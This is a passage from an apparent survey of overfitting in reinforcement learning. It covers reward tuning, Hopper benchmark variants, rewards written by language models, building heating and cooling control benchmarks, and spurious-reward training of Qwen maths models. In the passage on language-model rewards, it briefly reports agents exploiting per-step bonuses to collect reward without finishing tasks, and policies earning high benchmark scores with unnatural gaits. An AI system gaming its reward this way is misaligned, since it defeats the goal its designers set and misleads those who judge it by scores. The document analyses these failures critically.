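The study's evidence of overfitting is less clear. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, Booth and colleagues classed 15 (68%) as having overfitted, because one of the participant's earlier rewards beat the final one by at least 20,000 fed steps (four per episode) with standard versions of PPO, DDQN or A2C. But the test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it can't show that the final reward was better with those, and some of the 15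 may simply have chosen a worse reward. Averaging over all three algorithms gave a lower figure, 11 of 24 participants (46%).

### Two versions of a one-legged robot

Researchers who use a standard benchmark usually use its reward function too. Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop forward on one leg, is in two widely used collections, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested whether algorithms do equally well on both versions.

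| | OpenAI Gym | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | three joints | one extra joint in the torso |
| Reward | bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small cost for effort | between 0 and 1 per step |
| After a fall | the attempt ends | the attempt continues to step 1,000 with zero reward while the robot is down |

Voelcker and colleagues trained new agents on each version, with 30 random seeds and each algorithm's published settings. SAC, which learns directly from experience, solved the Gym version but did poorly on the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model that predicts the effects of actions, matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version, even after moderate tuning.

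A paper that used only Gym could have reported that learning a model helps a robot to hop, while one that used only the DeepMind version could have reported the opposite. Neither conclusion would hold for hopping robots in general. TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on the DeepMind version, so the task is not too hard for model-learning methods in general. The failures of MBPO and ALM look more like method overfitting, since researchers developed both on Gym. The study didn't test whether algorithms developed on the DeepMind version do poorly on Gym.

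It is unclear which difference between the two versions matters most. Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version without ending the attempt after a fall. MBPO then performed poorly, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so the rule about falls can't by itself explain ALM's failure.

The rule had a larger effect on DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no task reward and is designed to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In its original tests on Gym, DIAYN learned various ways of moving, partly because lying still in a distinctive position would end the attempt. The DeepMind version doesn't have this rule, and there DIAYN mostly learned to hold different static poses.

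### When a fitted reward is harmless

An engineer might reply that fitting a reward to one algorithm does no harm if that algorithm will produce the deployed policy. The reward is needed only during training, and a good policy is still good even if another algorithm would have failed with the same reward. Voelcker and colleagues make a related distinction between a benchmark, which should show how well a method works in general, and an engineer's simulator of one particular robot, which is used to develop a controller for that robot.

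The reply holds if the engineer checks the finished policy against the true goal throughout its operation space, and if nobody uses the result to rank algorithms. It doesn't justify the invalid rewards in Hungry Thirsty, because any algorithm that maximises them would learn the wrong behaviour. If the system needs retraining later, the algorithm and its settings must also still suit the task. A new scenario can force a change of settings, as when the parking agent needed a new learning rate for parallel parking, and in Hungry Thirsty a new learning rate was enough to change the ranking of the reward functions.

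PPO was long the standard algorithm for training walking robots in simulation. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) presented a faster alternative based on TD3 and trained a simulated humanoid with a reward that others had tuned for PPO. With this reward, PPO produced a natural walk, but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but with them PPO learned slowly and produced a gait too slow to be useful.

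Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye, on one robot, but they tested both rewards with both algorithms, which makes the mismatch convincing. They also found that retuning was quick because FastTD3 trains fast. By December 2025, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* had extended this approach to full-body control of humanoids. When training takes minutes, an engineer can quickly retune a reward that suits only one algorithm, but such a reward still distorts published comparisons, where most readers see only the scores.

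### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. Eureka, a 2024 system, used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. It trains a policy with each candidate, keeps the best candidate and has GPT-4 improve it. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But the candidates vary widely in quality. In one round on a button-pressing task, described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails, so designers have to generate many and pick the best.

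This selection can fit a reward to one learner just as human tuning does. For example, the Eureka-style search in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) fixes the observations, the actions and PPO's settings before it starts, then revises only the reward. It therefore never tests whether a candidate would have worked better with another learning rate. Booth and colleagues had already suggested that automated methods should optimise the reward and the other choices together.

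Few researchers have tested whether the finished rewards carry over. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025) had vision language models write rewards for a simulated human body with 700 muscles, based on videos of its movements. They developed one reward for walking on flat ground and reused it, unchanged, in other conditions. The table shows how far the body walked in ten seconds.

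| Condition | Reward from flat ground (m) | Reward developed for the condition (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 2.41 | 2.76 |
| Slope | 1.99 | 2.25 |
| Weakened leg muscles | 5.12 | 4.80 |

With the reused reward, the distance travelled was 12% to 13% shorter on rough and sloping ground but no shorter with weakened muscles. This is mild overfitting at most, perhaps because terms for height, balance and forward speed are useful on any terrain.

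Soedarmadji and colleagues developed their rewards with a planner that needs no training. They also gave one of these rewards, for pouring from a bottle, to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned the task without further tuning. This is encouraging, but it is one task and one change of algorithm, and completing a task is a lower standard than performing as well as with a reward designed for the new algorithm.

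Wang and colleagues tested only PPO and explicitly make no claim about other algorithms. Their language model often repeated the human experts' mistake of giving a bonus at every step, which let agents collect reward without finishing the task. On a task where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, feedback about such faults helped the model write rewards that raised success from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. On a small grid with lava, however, shaping lowered PPO's success rate from 64.4% with the original reward to 38.2% with the model's first attempt and 54.4% after revisions.

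A language model can also write a new reward for each robot or algorithm, an advantage that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) emphasises. The procedure for writing rewards then has to generalise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 possible improvements to such procedures, and only four clearly helped across tasks and methods. However, tuning on a few scenarios evidently doesn't always produce a narrow result. A procedure tuned on just four robot-arm tasks ranked above six published methods over 21 tasks, as did a variant that differed in one setting. Both still ranked above those methods when the comparison excluded every task used in development.

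High scores can be misleading, though. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A better search for reward functions would only find more ways to score well on such a benchmark.

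One remedy is to choose rewards by how well agents perform in conditions they did not train in. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents with shaped rewards and selects among these rewards by the agents' scores in separate validation environments. On four simulated control tasks, this method did better in unseen environments than ordinary PPO trained in a single fixed environment. PPO kept improving in its training environment while its test scores stalled or became unstable. The new method used validation scores that PPO did not have, so the comparison supports using varied conditions more than it supports any particular way of shaping rewards.

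## Building energy control: training and testing across many buildings

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to control heating and cooling have mostly worked on one building at a time. In July 2026 a group in Montreal published Building2Building, a benchmark of 6,000 simulated buildings that lets researchers test agents in buildings the agents have never controlled. In its main experiment, agents trained on many houses did clearly worse in new houses than agents trained in those houses. Designers can still fit a method to a benchmark, even one this broad.

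### How buildings differ

Every few minutes, a building's controller decides how much heated or cooled air or water each part of the building gets. It has to keep people comfortable while using as little energy as possible. Most buildings use PID controllers, which correct the temperature according to how far it is from the target, how long it has been away from it and how fast it is changing. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of PID controllers to their simplicity, robustness and low cost.

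The simplest model of a room's temperature T is

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, C is the heat the room stores per degree, R is the resistance of its walls to heat flow, and Q is the heat from equipment, people and sunshine. With Q at zero, the product RC determines how fast the room cools. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the heating goes off in two rooms at 21 °C. After five hours, a room with an RC of 20 hours has cooled to 16.4 °C, while one with an RC of 100 hours is still at 20.0 °C. A policy that switches off the heating five hours before closing time would save energy in the second room and leave people cold in the first.

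Weather, sensors and equipment also differ between buildings. A house may have a single heat pump, while an office block has dozens of fans, dampers and valves, so a neural network built for one often cannot run in the other.

### One building at a time

According to *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), the usual study picks one building, connects it to a simulator and shows that an agent saves energy without making people uncomfortable. Earlier collections offered little choice of building. BOPTEST has about 12, Energym 14 and Sinergym about 30.

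Shieh and Fu (2026), in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, point out that participants in a competition on BOPTEST could tune their controllers to the test by rerunning the scored scenarios, which no real building allows. *Smart building HVAC control challenge* (2026) reports that the winning entries cut the cost of heat by 36% to 76% relative to a baseline. It also acknowledges that it is hard to make a competition fair while promoting solutions that work in real buildings.

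The best-documented hand-crafting is in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, where Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that ran the machines that chill water for air conditioning at two real sites, a university campus and a commercial complex. They used expert knowledge to choose 50 measurements as inputs. They worked with the building-management company Trane and the facility managers to set 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. They also wrote rules for decisions with long-lasting effects and for discarding unpromising actions.

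In three-month trials, the agent used about 9% less energy than the existing rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned that controller beforehand, so it was not a weak baseline. Both sites used the same core algorithm, so at least that part of the method was not specific to one building. The trials were too short to test the components separately, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from the hand-crafted ones.

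### Six thousand simulated buildings

Building2Building covers six types of building, with 1,000 examples of each. One generator produces houses that match the statistics of Quebec's housing stock. Another starts from standard designs for commercial buildings in 16 North American locations and varies their size, windows, insulation and air leakage within limits based on a building standard. In each location, 90% of the buildings are for training and 10% for testing, so the agent is tested on new buildings in climates it has already encountered in training.

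All agents observe the weather, the date and time, indoor temperatures and energy use per square metre. To make different buildings comparable, the benchmark also represents each building as a graph of its zones (areas with their own temperature control) and equipment. Nodes of the same type have the same kinds of inputs and actions, so one neural network can handle buildings of different sizes, just as the graph agents in network defence could handle an extra machine.

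The reward for each step is

r = −(average of (T − T*)² over all zones) − w · E/E₀

where T* is the target temperature, E is the energy used and w is the weight on energy. E₀ is the average energy use of a conventional controller in buildings of the same type and climate. With w = 0.5, using as much energy as that controller costs the same as a temperature error of 0.7 °C in every zone.

Dividing by E₀ only partly succeeds in making one weight work in every building. When Taboga and colleagues raised w, agents in a small office learned to switch the equipment off, while temperatures in a medium office hardly changed. They chose w = 0.5 because it caused no such failure in a sample of test buildings, so even this general reward function depends partly on the buildings used for scoring.

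The conventional controller uses feedback to adjust airflow and raises or lowers the supply air temperature in small steps. Taboga and colleagues tuned its settings on the test buildings, separately for each type and climate. They then trained PPO agents in eight test buildings of each type, using the same PPO settings for all of them. The table shows the agents' results when they had to hold 21 °C and energy use did not count. Each score is the agent's total penalty divided by the conventional controller's, so a score below 1 means the agent did better.

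| Building type | Zones | Actions | Median score, better season | Median score, worse season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Fast-food restaurant | 2 | 4 | 0.26 | 1.12 |
| Warehouse | 3 | 5 | 1.03 | 2.32 |
| Shop | 5 | 9 | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Small office | 5 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Medium office | 15 | 36 | 1.65 | 2.80 |

A study limited to houses in the better season could have reported that PPO removes 91% of the penalty, while one limited to shops would have found PPO worse than ordinary control all year. Taboga and colleagues also tested targets that depend on occupancy, and repeated both tasks with the energy penalty added. Across all four tasks and both seasons, PPO won 101 of 320 comparisons in the five commercial building types. It won only two of 64 in shops, but all 16 in medium offices when targets depended on occupancy and the energy penalty applied.

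Policy overfitting can't explain the agents' defeats, because every agent ran in the building where it had trained. Unequal tuning may explain some of them, since the conventional controller had settings for each building type and climate and PPO did not.

### One agent for many houses

To compare general agents with specialists, Taboga and colleagues used single-zone houses in winter, again with a constant target and no energy penalty. They trained three kinds of PPO agent, each for four million steps:

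- 100 specialists, each trained and tested in one of the 100 test houses;
- a general agent that moved to another training house after every simulated winter;
- a general agent that also received five facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction.

The specialists did best by a substantial margin, and the general agent with the extra facts did better than the one without. The paper shows the gap only in a chart, without numbers. All three kinds of agent usually kept the temperature near the target, but both general agents failed in a few houses, while the specialists were consistently good. A landlord with 100 houses might care more about those failures than about the median result.

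The gap combines two effects. A single policy may be unable to suit every house equally well, and it may also have overfitted to the training houses. The general agents' scores in their training houses would have helped separate the two, but the paper doesn't report them.

Each agent trained for four million steps, or about 154 simulated winters of 25,920 steps each. A specialist spent all of them in one house, while a general agent spent each winter in a house drawn from a pool of about 900. Longer training might have narrowed the gap. Together, the 100 specialists also needed 100 times as much training as one general agent.

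The specialists had no inputs, rewards or settings designed for their particular house, so the experiment measures the advantage of training in a house but not the further advantage of hand-tuning an agent for it. The experiment also does not cover commercial buildings. Taboga and colleagues trained one policy on four types of commercial building at once and tested it in 20 unseen buildings. The policy beat the conventional controller in some of them, but the researchers did not compare it with specialists.

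A general policy may lose very little when buildings are alike. *The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with home batteries in which a policy trained on any one house worked about as well in the others as policies trained there. But all the houses were in one Californian neighbourhood and had the same weather. The team that won the competition on these houses judged that reinforcement learning found better solutions on known data but offered no guarantee of how it would perform in new buildings.

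### Tuning for hidden buildings

A designer gains nothing by memorising one building when the score covers hundreds, but can still tune a method to the benchmark's whole range, as with any generalised domain. Building2Building's test buildings are publicly available, so designers can also check their choices against them.

The organisers of the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition that runs until January 2027, keep the test buildings secret. Participants receive six simulated buildings, and the final score comes from six others, with weather from five places absent from the training data (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026, *The Smart Buildings Challenge*). The organisers also scan entries for hard-coded building identifiers. During development, however, a public leaderboard scores entries on some of the hidden combinations of building and weather. Shieh and Fu used it to tune one of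 their entries, a rule-based controller.

Their main entry doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it shows what designers can still tune when the buildings are hidden. It plans with a simple heat model of each zone, which starts from estimates based on the floor plan and improves as data arrive. The same program therefore adapts to each building, which places it between a single fixed policy and a controller hand-tuned for each site. On three sets of unseen buildings, its penalty was 84% to 90% lower than that of the competition's PID baseline. Its improvement over the tuned rule-based controller was only 4% to 17%, so most of the apparent gain came from the weakness of the PID baseline.

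Shieh and Fu used an automatic search to set twelve of the controller's constants. The new values improved the score in all 18 scenarios in one set of unseen buildings, by 2.4% overall. In a second set with harsher weather, they made the score 4.1% worse, mainly because of one extremely cold scenario. Restoring the old values of two constants in the heat model removed this loss, and they kept the other ten new values. Shieh and Fu would have kept all twelve if they had tested only the first set.

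The constants behind the floor-plan estimates also worked better in the competition's simulator than in another simulator, BOPTEST. During a typical heating period on an office floor in BOPTEST, the version that used these estimates without updating them consumed 39% more energy than the full controller and caused 2.5 times as much discomfort. In a simplified version of the competition's simulator, with buildings that Shieh and Fu generated themselves, keeping either the floor plan or the updates had avoided most of the loss caused by removing both. BOPTEST provided only one building for this test, but the result shows that success in many generated buildings can depend on the simulator they share.

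Finally, the competition's score doesn't penalise cold in an empty building, and its simulator doesn't model freezing. In the coldest test, Shieh and Fu's controller let one unoccupied zone fall to −30.3 °C, which could burst the pipes in a real building. Aiming for at least 5 °C in empty zones raised the controller's average penalty by 0.7% to 5.1%, so a team that cares only about its rank has a reason to leave out frost protection. Adding more buildings would not remove that incentive, because the score would still not penalise cold in empty ones.

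### Trials in real buildings

Recent trials still require a lot of work for each site. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, built a detailed simulation of one real home, trained agents in it and installed the best one in the home without further training. The agent kept the rooms within their comfort limits during part of a heating season. This is good evidence that a policy can move from a simulation to the building it represents, but it doesn't show how well the policy would work in another building.

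*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two controllers, each run for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Reinforcement learning used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the house, used 18.1% less (4.4% to 30.9%). These intervals are far too wide to rank the two controllers. The reinforcement learning controller also kept the house cooler, which probably explains part of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

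Mulayim and colleagues estimate that adding another house would take about six days of engineering with reinforcement learning and nine with model predictive control. Six days of work may be justified for a university's cooling plant, but hardly for one family's heating, so the case for a general agent is strongest where the savings per building are small.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system whose first version learned in a separate simulator for each unit, built from that unit's recorded data. The team retired that version partly because the simulators were fragile and often failed to capture how a valve affects a room. The new version uses one policy for all types of unit and learns every night from the hotel's own records. It runs on 104 units, but so far it only logs its recommendations, so its savings are unknown. The organisers of the Smart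 Buildings Challenge plan to try winning entries in real buildings after the contest, which would show whether success in generated buildings carries over to real ones.

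## Mathematical reasoning in language models: training recipes tested on one model family

Researchers who train language models to solve mathematics problems can also fit their methods to a narrow test. In early 2025, many of them started from the same family of open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and tested the results on a few small public problem sets. Studies from that year found that random rewards could raise these scores almost as much as correct rewards, that Qwen models could recite many of the test problems, and that several published gains disappeared on retesting.

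### Rewarding correct answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action. When the model finishes its solution to a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

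A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and GRPO compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight solutions get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

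The counterpart of a scenario here is one base model combined with one small test set. A base model has learned from a huge collection of text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. People still design several parts of the system around it:

- the prompt, including the chat template, a fixed format that marks where the question ends and the answer begins;
- the answer checker, which has to find the final answer and recognise that 0.5 equals 1/2;
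- the filter that selects the training problems;
- changes to the loss, the formula that training minimises;
- the settings for generating answers, such as their maximum length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights and extra mathematical training, with each of five rewards, keeping the training problems and all other settings the same. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much each reward added to this score after 300 training steps.

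| Reward | A solution receives 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

A researcher who invented a reward and tested it only on this model could therefore report a 20-point gain even if the reward contained no information about mathematics.

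The random and incorrect rewards almost never helped models outside the Qwen family. Two versions of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards, which shows that these models could be trained. The failure of the other rewards fits the pattern of method overfitting, in which a method fails even after retraining in a new setting, here a new base model rather than a new road junction.

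Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern in two published methods, one that uses the majority vote of the model's own attempts as the correct answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on Llama or OLMo2. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families and including random and format rewards as baselines.

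### The baseline of 49.4%

Some of the gain came from a weak baseline. Shao and colleagues measured the 49.4% with Qwen's official system prompt, but the model is very sensitive to prompts. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% (apparently percentage points), nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

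*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from training restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings for each model and measured 64.3% for the same untrained model on MATH-500 in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Compared with that figure, Shao and colleagues' final scores are gains of about 14 points for correct rewards, 6 or 7 for random rewards and none for format rewards. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different test software and prompts, but it suggests that Shao and colleagues' weak baseline accounted for about half of the gain from correct rewards and more than half of the gain from random ones.

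### Code that never runs

Shao and colleagues looked for a behaviour in Qwen models that training could strengthen even when the rewards were uninformative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. On average across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code contributed 58.3% of the total gain.

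To test whether code caused the improvement, they forced several untrained models to begin every answer with a line introducing a Python solution. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points but lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4 and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. A reward for writing Python would therefore look useful when tested on one model but harm others, even within the Qwen family.

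Python use can't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful behaviours, such as less repetition.

### How random rewards can teach anything

Random rewards may have a net effect on a model because of clipping, a safety feature that GRPO shares with PPO. Without clipping, their effects should cancel out on average, since they favour no answer over another. Clipping limits how far one batch of solutions can change a token's probability. If r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, clipping cancels any further push away from the old value once r is below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε. A typical value of ε is 0.2.

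Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, for which the clipping limits are 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 and 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. Between these limits, random pushes up and down balance. If the probability drifts below 0.68, clipping cancels the downward pushes but leaves the upward ones, so the token becomes more likely again. Clipping would cancel upward pushes only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. On balance, tokens that were already very likely become even more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets no such advantage, because its limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are both reachable.

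Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by training with random rewards and no clipping. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably produced the gain of about 21 points, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance. The February 2026 revision of their paper makes clipping the main explanation. The apparent success of the random reward thus came from a detail of the loss formula combined with the tendencies of one model family.

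### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues suspected that the most likely tokens belonged to memorised solutions. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem and checked whether it completed the rest word for word. The table shows how often two models did so.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
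| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, many of which nobody could solve without the missing text. On LiveMathBench, which was new, it answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the older problems, probably with their solutions.

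This is also a kind of policy overfitting that designers of a training recipe can cause without doing anything wrong, because the base model has already been trained on test problems even though the designers may never use them.

### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards help on unfamiliar problems by writing a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

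The answers were often long decimals, which the model hardly ever got exactly right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have taught it little. For the correct reward they therefore used

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the right one and ε is now just a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.1 earns about 0.95 and one that is off by 1 earns about 0.5.

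With this reward the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random and incorrect rewards brought at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gains gradually disappeared on the ten-step problems. Giving 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones quickly ruined performance. So correct rewards can teach Qwen something new, and strong mathematical ability isn't enough to make random rewards work on every kind of problem.

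Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 mainly because of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data. However, their arithmetic problems are not just new but also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. Writing code without running it may help a model set up a geometry problem but not multiply long decimals. If so, random rewards could fail on the arithmetic problems even if memorisation played no part in the MATH-500 results.

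### Memory or habit

Both groups agree that clipping strengthens what the base model already tends to write. They disagree about whether it mainly strengthens memorised answers or a useful way of working.

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by repeating stored answers. But when they retold the problems as different stories, it stopped writing code. This suggests the model had learned methods that depended on familiar wording, something between memorising answers and general skill.

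New competition problems are a fairer test than arithmetic. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while all other rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. This supports the memory explanation, though each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

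Later studies haven't settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. But the test problems could still have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers that it says cause the model to switch from reasoning to recall. But it treats every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

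### Thirty problems and a lot of noise

Even without leaks, a test of 30 problems is a poor basis for ranking methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of nine models 20 times with different random seeds, which affected only the choice of tokens in the model's answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40.

One of the models was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its much larger R1 model. It averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.8 = 6.8 points. A training recipe that has no effect would appear at least 7 points better in about 15% of such comparisons, and in more if its designers report the best of several runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the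 standard deviation of each score to about 1.5 points.

Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds. One model scored 22.2% with one testing package and 17.7% with another. A short limit on answer length lowered scores by cutting off long solutions before they reached an answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend a checker that recognises equivalent expressions, since a strict one can make a model that has only learned the expected format look better at mathematics.

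### Published recipes on equal terms

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on the same software and hardware, tuning the settings for each model and averaging the results over several runs. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | none | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 30.5 |
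| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 | 30.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 | 30.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen's own instruct version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 35.0 |
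| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen's own instruct version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 | 34.9 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR still gained about 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, while FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on the 2024 test and 4.7 on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret FastCuRL's smaller gain on the newer test as a sign of overfitting, but each test has only 30 problems, so the difference is too small to be sure.

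The contrast is much sharper for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR raised its score by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lowered it by 0.9 on AIME 2025, while Oat-Zero raised it by 7.3 and 0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues again suspect overfitting. Memorisation may be a more specific cause, since Wu and colleagues found that this base model could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems from memory and none from 2025. If so, the recipes' designers need not have tuned anything to AIME 2024. AIME 2025 may also be harder, which would leave a weak model less room to improve.

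However, both recipes doubled the model's score on Minerva, where it showed almost no sign of memorisation. Training with correct rewards evidently did more than help the model recall memorised answers, although some of the gain may come from learning the expected format. Open Reasoner Zero is another exception to the poor results, as it beat Qwen's own instruct version on five of the six tests, including AIME 2025.

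Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, produced larger gains that carried over better to AIME 2025. This comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because the solutions came from larger models that were already good at mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't prevent overfitting either. OpenThinker2 did far better than its predecessor OpenThinker on both AIME tests but fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the tests on which it did worse were missing from its developers' announcement, and they suspect that the developers selected the training data to suit the tests they reported.

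### Frontier models and unfamiliar tasks

All these results come from small open models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a far more difficult benchmark than AIME. The model had also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which it could not have done by memorising existing solutions because there were none.

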